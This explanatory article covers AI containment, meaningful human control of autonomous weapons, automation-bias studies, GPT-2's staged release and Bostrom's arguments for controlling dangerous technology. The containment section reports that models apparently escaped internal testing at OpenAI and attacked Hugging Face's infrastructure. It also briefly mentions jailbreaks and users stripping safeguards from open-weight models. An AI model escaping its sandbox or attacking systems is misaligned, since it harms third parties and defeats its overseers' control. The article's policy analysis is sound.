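# Who decides when AI is deployed: containment, meaningful human control and the spread of AI capabilities

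## What containment and human control mean, and where deployment is decided

Containment of artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea that people should keep the power to limit who gets a powerful AI system, restrict what it does and shut it down. Its best-known advocate is Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and later chief executive of Microsoft AI. The main disagreements are over whether society should limit who gets powerful AI, whether it can, and who would control the limits. Supporters point to the harm that criminals, hostile states or the systems themselves might do. Critics answer that the technology will spread whatever anyone decides, or that the limits would give far too much power to a few companies and governments. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because "containment", "control" and "deployment" each have several meanings.

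Suleyman and Bhaskar, in *The Coming Wave* (2023), define containment as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". Suleyman wants to contain a whole technology, in the hands of everyone who might build or use it, which sealing off one machine would not achieve. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), he warned against picturing a "magic box" and described a set of interlocking technical, social and legal guardrails, with literal sealing-off only for extreme cases such as rogue malware or pathogens. In a radio interview, Marketplace's *It’s imperative* (2023), he said that people should always be able to slow or stop any technology, at any point in its development or deployment. He also agreed with the interviewer that he was arguing for something he considers close to impossible, because technologies get cheaper and easier to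 use and end up everywhere. In AI, the spread of an ability from its first developer to other companies, states and individuals is called capability diffusion. Nonproliferation is a policy of limiting who can obtain a dangerous capability.

Alignment is separate from containment and means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers intend. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) uses "contain" to mean "secure and control" and "align" to mean making a system "care" enough about humans not to harm them. He thinks a system that keeps improving itself would need constant containment and alignment from every developer and government. Either can exist without the other. An aligned model will still do something terrible if that is what its makers want. A badly aligned model may do no damage as long as the limits around it hold.

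Engineers use "containment" in a narrower sense, to mean isolating one system so that it cannot act on the world outside, which is also called sandboxing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, rates sandboxing as an effective way to limit the harm an AI agent can do, though it rules out some tasks altogether (an agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser). Reports that an AI "escaped containment" usually use the word in this sense. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share models, detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure. Days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping internal testing, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton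 and Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists also seem to use the narrower sense in an open letter they signed in October 2026. They asked for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack, and to record when containment fails, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

### Behaviour, spread and use

Arguments about control also merge three things that can vary independently. Behaviour is what a system does when somebody runs it, including which requests it refuses and whether it stays within its permissions. Spread is about who can run it. Use is the decision to apply a system to a particular task, such as screening job applicants or picking military targets.

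The attack on Hugging Face came out of a company's own testing, so a rule about which customers may have a model would not have prevented it. The problem there was how the model behaved. When a model faultlessly follows a fraudster's instructions, the problem is who has it. And even if only a few people have a well-behaved model, they may still give it a job it should not have.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight. Control means operational measures that people take before or while a system runs to prevent failures, such as a filter that blocks harmful answers. Oversight means review after the fact and policy decisions, and it includes liability for damage. Manheim and Homewood add that oversight can prevent a failure only if control is also in place. For example, a government may decide that a model is too dangerous to stay in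 use, but the decision has no effect unless someone can turn the model off.

They are also wary of the usual safeguard on use, the "human in the loop" who approves what the machine proposes. If the human only approves an output that the computer has already determined, this adds only the appearance of oversight to an automated process. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard that grew out of debates on autonomous weapons. It requires that people can understand, direct and stop the system, and that others can hold them responsible for what it does.

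### Models, weights and computing power

Whether anyone can turn an AI model off depends on where its weights are. An AI model is a program that has learned from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights after the network makes a mistake so that its next attempt is slightly better, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, which form a very large file. Anyone who has that file and enough hardware can run the model.

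Computing power, or "compute", means specialised chips and the software and infrastructure that support them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first long stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Much of the dispute arises because few organisations can afford to make a leading model, but almost anyone could pass one on.

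The public usually uses AI through a system built around one or more models. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Most such models are not fully open source, because their developers do not release the training code and data. The download also does not include the filters and monitoring that a company runs on its own servers.

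### Who decides, and who can take it back

"Deployment" sounds like a single event. In practice it is a chain of decisions, and different people make them.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Can they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| To train a model | The developer, within limits that money, chips and government policy set | Yes: the developer can stop the run or leave the result unused |
| To use it inside the company | The developer | Yes, apart from harm already done |
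| To give it to chosen users | The developer, sometimes at a government's request | Yes, by ending their access |
| To offer it to the public as a service | The developer; a government may order it withdrawn | Yes, within hours |
| To publish the weights | The developer | No |
| To use it for a particular task | The customer or operator | They can stop, but some consequences stay |

Very few organisations decide whether to train powerful AI models. Suleyman told Marketplace in 2023 that only about 20 in the world could train really powerful ones, and he worried about a decade when 200 million people might be able to. Governments influence this step mainly through policies on chips and data. A training run lasts weeks or months, so there is time to change course.

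Internal use gets the least outside attention. A company can put a model to work on its own research or code before anyone else has heard of it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about such systems. Customers and officials who might object later often have no part in this stage. The developer can switch the model off, but as Hugging Face found, harm can reach other companies before any release.

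A restricted release gives the model to selected users, often so that they can find faults before more people get it. Developers sometimes add users in steps, which is called staged release. The company normally picks the users, although in 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, the German broadcaster DW reported. A public service is open to nearly everyone, but the level of access varies. Some users get only an app. Others send requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API), and some may also fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes). In all these arrangements, the weights can stay on computers that the developer controls.

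### Why a service can be withdrawn and weights cannot

A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can withdraw it by no longer answering requests. The clearest example so far came on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department sent an export control directive to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic needed a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to foreign nationals on its own staff. The firm called the step unprecedented.

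The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That evening, Simon Willison (2026), who writes about software, had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It received a reply just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time and an error message at 9:59. So a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people became unavailable a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. The withdrawal was reversed about three weeks later, when the department lifted the controls and Anthropic announced Fable's return, as DW reported.

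It is less clear who made the decision. The government's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, including Americans. It did so while disputing the government's reason. The letter gave no details, but the company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards, and considered the finding minor. If that is right, officials responded to a concern about the model's behaviour by restricting access to it.

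If the weights of Fable 5 had been public, the same order could have achieved very little, because once a developer releases a model's weights, each person with a copy decides separately whether to deploy it. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier to casual misuse, but copies remain on private computers and determined people can put them online again. The developer also cannot fix a fault for everyone at once, because users may ignore an update. Users can also train the safeguards away, or delete the code that blocks harmful requests, without the developer seeing it.

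The permanence of an open-weight release is also part of its appeal. Researchers can study the model closely, small companies can adapt it to a minority language or a medical task, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Nobody can suddenly cut off their access to the model.

Withdrawing a service does not recover what users have already taken from the model, including outputs they can use to train other models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Weights can also leave a company through theft or a leak. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of theft, but stolen weights would be about as hard to recall as published ones.

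The decision to use a model for a particular task usually falls to an organization outside the laboratory that developed it, such as a hospital, an army, or a bank that builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model. The provider of a hosted model keeps some control because it can set terms, filter requests and close accounts. An operator that has downloaded the model's weights can run it without asking the provider. Operators can stop using a system at any time, but they may be unable to undo its effects.

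### The main positions

Suleyman said in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) that he would rather people act too early, even if that slows some innovation, and he wants governments and companies to build containment together. Hinton and Bengio want an international body to set standards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with safeguards before each step up. According to Constantin, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, believes laboratories that cannot control their AI should not release it. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Some researchers go further and call for a halt to the development of superintelligence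 because they do not expect developers to solve alignment in time.

*Beyond the binary*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), takes a middle position on publishing model weights. It proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of release. In the summer of 2026, the AI Safety Newsletter covered two open letters, one stressing the importance of open-weight models and the other calling for control over the pace of AI development. Some critics of containment fear the people who would control the limits more than they fear the spread of the technology. They would accept the risks of wide access to keep a few people from controlling the decision.

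## From 2013: autonomous weapons and what makes human control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate on autonomous weapons through *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by the small campaign group Article 36. Once activated, autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human input. In March 2013 a British defence minister assured Parliament that weapon systems would always operate under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described a drone searching an area for a type of target, and said it would be "only a small technical step" for the drone to fire based on its own sensors, without human approval. The ministry thought this would be legal as long as the system applied the laws of war properly.

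Article 36 pointed out that the minister's promise ruled out very little. Somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, even when the weapon picks all its own targets, so a government can nearly always claim that a human is in control. The group therefore asked for meaningful human control over each attack and listed three requirements. The people planning an attack must know what is in the target area, why the system has proposed a particular target and what the weapon will do there. A person must deliberately start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

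In a background paper for a UN meeting, Article 36 (2016) explained why it had chosen a word as loose as "meaningful" to describe human control. It started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really in control either. Human control therefore had to involve more than pressing a button, and "meaningful" stood for the requirements that governments still had to work out. Critics called the word vague. Article 36 answered that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until somebody defined the kind of control required.

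The same paper added that control weakens as a weapon covers more ground or runs for longer, because people and vehicles move and the commander's aims may change. It also warned that the meaning of "an attack" could broaden. The laws of war require commanders to judge, for each attack, whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. If a commander could treat a week of autonomous strikes across a whole region as one attack, a single judgement at the start would have to cover all of them.

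### The UN talks

The phrase spread quickly. IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported that Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war". In May 2014, delegations from 87 countries attended the first meeting on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular kinds of arms. Meaningful human control became a major theme there, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, and Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks.

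Much of the phrase's appeal came from people understanding it differently. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Some meant control over the weapon as a whole, some meant control over its critical functions (choosing and engaging targets), and others meant control over each attack. These readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same weapon. A commander who sends an armed drone to patrol a fixed area for six hours controls the weapon by setting its limits, but may know nothing about a particular target it hits. Human Rights Watch (2016) took the strictest reading, control over each attack, and argued that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee it. Governments that wanted such weapons therefore had reason to suspect that accepting the phrase meant accepting a ban.

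The US Defense Department has its own wording, requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgment can come entirely before launch, whereas many people take "control" to mean that someone can still step in afterwards. "Appropriate" lets the amount of judgment depend on the circumstances. The practical requirements are closer to Article 36's than the wording suggests. Wood (2026), a philosopher writing in *Ethics and Information Technology*, notes that the department's 2023 directive also requires that trained operators be able to understand a weapon readily, see its status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

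In December 2024, Russia told the UN that it considers human control an important constraint on weapons with AI and that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear definition in international law, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Russia is right about the missing definition, but it is less clear why that should count against negotiating one. Russia also raised the same objection to the compromise term that other states had spent years working on.

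That compromise is "context-appropriate human control and judgment". The chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons put it into the draft text, and by 2025 most states supported it (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). The phrase included each camp's preferred term but did not settle whether the law already requires such control. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross held that the laws of war imply it, while the United States regarded it as useful guidance on how to comply. India and Israel asked whether it would apply during design, deployment and use alike. The group had agreed years earlier that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. That principle establishes who is responsible for an attack, but not what they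 must know or be able to stop.

In September 2026 the expert group met for the last time before its mandate ran out. On the final day the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards from its text, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a fuller summary for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that clauses on predictable and reliable operation and on ethics were also removed. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as most other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. Several of the deleted clauses resembled rules in the Pentagon's own 2023 directive, so the United States seems to object more to other countries defining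 human control than to human control itself. President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, but by late September the government had published no new version.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that level of support halfway through the week, and Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, puts the CCW's membership at 128. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night's drafting. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly refused both expressions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.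 The legal status of the instrument remains unsettled. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the weakened text a sufficient basis for a treaty. The decision fell to the CCW's review conference in November.

The refusals also relate to the wider dispute about containment. The United States supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but later voted against a similar one. Its delegation warned of a global regime "designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Critics of containment make much the same complaint about civilian AI. In this case the states making it already have some of the strongest armed forces in the world, and without a treaty each decides for itself how much human control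 its weapons need.

### Tracking and tracing

Five years after Article 36's paper, there was still no detailed theory of what "meaningful human control" meant. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions that a system has to meet.

The first is tracking, which means that a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. If those people would want it to hold back when a school bus appears, the presence of a school bus must affect what it does.

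The second condition, tracing, is that the outcome of the system's operation can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must properly understand what the system does and its moral significance, and so be able to accept responsibility for it. Without such a person, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where something bad happens and nobody is answerable.

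Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. On this account, a system can be under meaningful human control while nobody is watching it, and having someone sign off on everything it produces does not guarantee that control.

Suppose a hospital has more referrals than scanner appointments. Software gives each patient an urgency score, and a consultant approves every name on the list before the hospital sends letters. The developer trained the software on old records to predict which patients would later go to the emergency department. Patients who lived far away went less often, even when they were just as ill, so the software gives them lower scores. The consultant sees a name, an age and a score, and has about ten seconds for each patient.

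Tracking fails here because the consultant and the hospital want the sickest patients scanned first, while the software responds partly to how far away people live. The approval step doesn't fix this, since nothing on the screen would lead the consultant to suspect it. Tracing can hold or fail independently of tracking. If the hospital's medical director knew about the flaw and bought the software anyway, tracing holds, because someone who understood the system is answerable for the delays. If the developer corrects the scores so that they follow illness closely, but nobody at the hospital understands how the software works or where it goes wrong, tracking is much better but tracing fails. When a patient with a low score dies, the developer can blame the consultant for signing off, and the consultant can answer that the decision relied on the score.

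Better training data would help with the first failure. Fixing the second requires a person with the knowledge, time and authority to answer for the list, and adding another approval box would not provide one.

### What critics say the term demands

Wood thinks tracking is too strict a requirement. Someone who sets an office thermostat to 72 °F controls the temperature, even though the thermostat does not respond to moral reasons. If a colleague arrives whose illness makes a cold room dangerous, the thermostat will not adjust for this. In Wood's view, the person has then used their control badly but has not lost it. The laws of war also do not require weapons to respond to moral reasons, because those laws are addressed to humans.

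The comparison works well for machines like thermostats, whose users know what the machine responds to. But the consultant does not know that distance affects the scores, so it would be odd to blame the consultant for negligence the way Wood blames the forgetful office worker. Wood comes close to admitting this by requiring the people deploying a weapon to know its limitations.

Wood mainly objects to the demand for control over individual attacks, which he calls a "ban in disguise". Taken literally, it would outlaw anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades and that have to fire faster than anyone can approve. He argues that people can exercise control in advance. His example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to tell a tank from a car, but may mistake a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle for a tank. A responsible commander could keep it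 away from building sites, or use it near farmland only at night, when farmers are indoors but enemy tanks are still out. Commanders can also limit its range, how long it stays active and the kinds of target it may engage. Nobody can call the weapon back after launch, but its behaviour still follows decisions that a person made with some care.

This leaves a narrower disagreement than "ban in disguise" suggests. Article 36 accepted from the start that one attack can include several target objects, and its 2016 paper made area and duration part of its account of control. Both sides would probably allow an anti-tank weapon to hit three tanks in one valley in the next ten minutes. They disagree about a weapon that moves on from one attack to another without anyone assessing the new situation. Wood would allow it if the limits set beforehand were good enough, while Article 36 would not, because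 the commander's information gets steadily older. Wood also assumes that governments act in good faith and that the weapon does not go on learning after launch. Those assumptions are reasonable in a philosophical argument, but a treaty has to work even when governments do not act in good faith.

Another criticism is that public debate usually treats the operator with a hand on the abort button as the safeguard, although the operator has the least room to exercise control. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides human control among designers, commanders and operators. Designers choose the training data and decide what appears on the screen. Commanders choose where and when to use the weapon. Operators often have little time, and their interface may hide how uncertain the system is.

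Manheim and Homewood, whose distinction between control and oversight came up earlier, help show when that safeguard can work. A person watching a system in real time can prevent harm only if they understand what it is doing and can intervene before the damage happens. Some systems act too fast for this, and others are too poorly understood. For example, nobody can usefully supervise AI-written changes to a large program as they appear if even the program's developers cannot foresee their effects. In such cases, people can only set limits beforehand or review what happened afterwards. Review works reasonably well when people can undo the mistake, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment, but it works poorly for a missile strike because the harm cannot be reversed.

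Supervision can also fail when the system stays the same but its use changes. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain. The arrangement fails the first time someone sends children to school in it. They conclude that no existing method of supervision is good enough for some uses, and that whoever deploys a system should have to argue, for each risk, that their supervision is good enough.

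### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Bode (2026), a researcher on military AI, uses the term "nominal human control" for cases where people appear to check a system but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do it. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Bode told a UN meeting in June 2026 that this matters especially for software that suggests targets, where a human formally has the final say. Most experiments on automation bias come from civilian fields, and some of the clearest are from medicine.

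*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from a ChatGPT model alongside the usual reference sources. The advice was sound throughout for half of the doctors, while the other half saw advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic accuracy and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The sample is small, but the flawed advice lowered the scores of trained doctors who were free to ignore it.

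Experience gives some protection against automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each scan. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right rating for about 80% of scans when the suggestion was right and for about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Even the very experienced group therefore misrated more than half of the scans with wrong suggestions, which are the cases for which a hospital would want a human check.

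Human involvement can still improve results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone. That second difference was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good advice as well as accepting bad advice.

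These experiments measure accuracy, which is only part of the reason for having a supervisor. A hospital might accept slightly worse average results to have someone who can catch a rare disaster or answer questions from a patient's family. But the trials give little reason to think people are good at catching rare disasters. Participants saw wrong advice far more often than they would with a good commercial system, and they knew researchers were studying them. In ordinary work, after months of correct suggestions, people may well check less.

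### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and medical devices. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

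On paper this goes well beyond a person pressing "approve". It covers much of what Article 36 proposed in its 2016 paper, including information about the technology and the chance to intervene in time. The weak point is that people who can override a system may not do so when it is wrong. The doctors in Pakistan could disregard the advice, and their training had dealt with its faults. The radiologists could choose any rating they liked. Both arrangements would look good in a compliance review. The trial with trained doctors suggests that awareness of automation bias leaves much of the bias in place.

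Manheim and Homewood similarly complain that the Act assumes oversight is effective without offering evidence, and leaves standards bodies to work out what effective oversight would be. The experiments suggest one way to test whether oversight works. Before a hospital relies on its consultant as a safeguard, it could slip known errors into the list and count how many the consultant catches under the usual time pressure. If the consultant catches one in five, the hospital should not treat the approval as a safeguard. It could give the consultant more time, have them form a view before seeing the score, or restrict the software to cases where its errors do little harm. Regulators could read "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring such a test, although the article does not specify one.

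A test would still not fix the hospital's list if the consultant lacked the information to spot a problem. Article 14 deals more directly with the person supervising than with tracking, so much depends on the Act's other rules, such as those on training data and accuracy. The Act exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military purposes. European law therefore requires more human oversight of a bank's credit-scoring software than of the weapons for which campaigners coined the phrase "meaningful human control".

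## From 2019: the case for controlling who gets powerful AI

Human oversight helps only if the people running a system want it to work. Someone who uses a model for fraud will not appoint a person to oversee it, whatever the law requires. Supporters of containment therefore want to act earlier, by controlling who gets the model. OpenAI made an early attempt in February 2019, when it held back a language model because others might misuse it.

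### The staged release of GPT-2

The model was GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, it could continue for several paragraphs, and on familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. The company published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

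OpenAI knew that this could not last because, as it wrote, some researchers could already reproduce its results. It hoped only to limit who did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May it announced a staged release, in which it would publish larger and larger versions and study the effects of each, while selected partners examined the biggest ones early. The February version had 124 million weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, came out in November.

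The partners found some grounds for concern. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in a test by Cornell researchers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped to select the samples. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute trained the model further to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone. If a detector also misjudged one genuine post in twenty, it would wrongly flag 50,000 in every million.

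OpenAI released the full model anyway, because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and readers rated the text only slightly more credible than the previous version's (6.91 out of 10, up from 6.72). Other developers had also published larger models by then. This is an early example of reasoning about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

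By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Several developers of similar models, including Hugging Face, also held back their largest versions. But Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, rebuilt the full-size model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and published the weights while OpenAI was still withholding its own. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that many other people could do the same, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

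Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed it five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list eventually happened, but mostly with much better models that came far later. Probably the most disruptive use, which OpenAI had not listed, was filling the web with low-grade text to make money. Clark suspects that holding GPT-2 back led to more copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He also estimated that training such a model had become more than a hundred times cheaper in five years, and concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls that fast. The price has kept falling. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), puts the original training cost at about $43,000 and matched GPT-2's performance in January 2026 for about $73.

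Clark is right that nobody could have kept models like GPT-2 rare for good, but OpenAI only wanted to delay their spread, and it got about six months before the Brown students published their copy. Supporters of restricted release now use the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when people can prepare defences. GPT-2 is a poor test of whether a buffer is worth having, because there turned out to be little to defend against. Clark's point about cost also applies only to a fixed level of ability. The most capable models have become far more expensive to develop since 2019, so the companies that make them may still be able to control them for a while.

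Critics at the time saw a publicity stunt or a breach of academic norms. A more lasting problem is that OpenAI made every decision itself, including which outsiders could study the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose the early users, so that auditors could write unflattering reports without worrying about losing access. A staged release also needs good security. When Stability AI tried one with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

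### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), published the same year as GPT-2, the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a general argument for control, with much more dangerous technologies in mind. He compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or shades of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one only by luck.

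Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could hardly have kept the secret. To persuade his colleagues not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, and other physicists would have found the method anyway. Governments could have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed.

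The argument has these steps:

1. If technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain the ability to cause mass destruction cheaply and easily.
2. States cannot watch everyone closely enough to stop every individual or small group that prepares an attack.
3. States also cannot reliably cooperate on global dangers when their own security is at stake.
4. People's motives vary so much that a few would use the technology even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".
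5. Unless the conditions in steps 2 to 4 change enough, the devastation of civilisation is therefore extremely likely.

Bostrom calls the conditions in steps 2 to 4 the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Step 4 is hard to deny once millions of people have the means. Bostrom adds that making people less violent would help surprisingly little. Suppose a new weapon lets one person kill somewhere between a million people and everyone alive, and nobody knows the number in advance. Halving the number of would-be attackers would prevent disaster only in the few cases where all of them would be enough to cause it but half would not. He guesses that this would cut the risk by 5% or 10%.

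Step 1 is the uncertain one. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. As a remedy for the worst cases, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output. Bostrom does not recommend building it, and he acknowledges that it could help a despotic government survive. But he warns against waiting for proof of danger, because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond.

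Bostrom also suggests milder measures for particular technologies. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need to own the machines. A hosted AI model works much the same way. He also proposes slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, since the order in which they arrive can matter even if they all arrive eventually.

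But limiting access would not address every danger in the paper. Bostrom also describes a "safe first strike", where a weapon gives a large advantage to whichever state attacks first, and he lists AI among the technologies that might create such a situation. Two governments with exclusive access to such a system could be more dangerous than two thousand hobbyists with a weaker one. Keeping it from everybody else would not remove either government's reason to attack. Bostrom's proposed remedy is global governance strong enough to restrain states, which is much harder to achieve than a rule about who may download a model.

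### Why the least cautious decides

Most people who publish powerful AI models are not trying to destroy anything, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why good intentions may not be enough. When each member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for all of them. Suppose any one of twenty countries could cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. If nineteen decide that it would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, everyone has to live with the result.

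In the paper's model, an action has a true value for the common good, and each person's estimate of it is off by a random amount. Suppose the true value is −1, so nobody should act, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action is good. If p is this chance and N people judge independently, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is about 50% for four people and 97% for twenty. The group acts too often because the person with the highest estimate decides whether it acts, even though nobody in the model is selfish, reckless or biased.

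Publishing a model's weights fits this pattern well, since any developer can do it alone and no one can undo it. If ten companies have similar models and nine withhold theirs as too dangerous, their restraint achieves very little if the tenth publishes. The Brown students were in the tenth company's position with GPT-2, but their case shows that the person who acts alone is not necessarily wrong. OpenAI published the same kind of model within a few months, and the harm it had feared did not appear.

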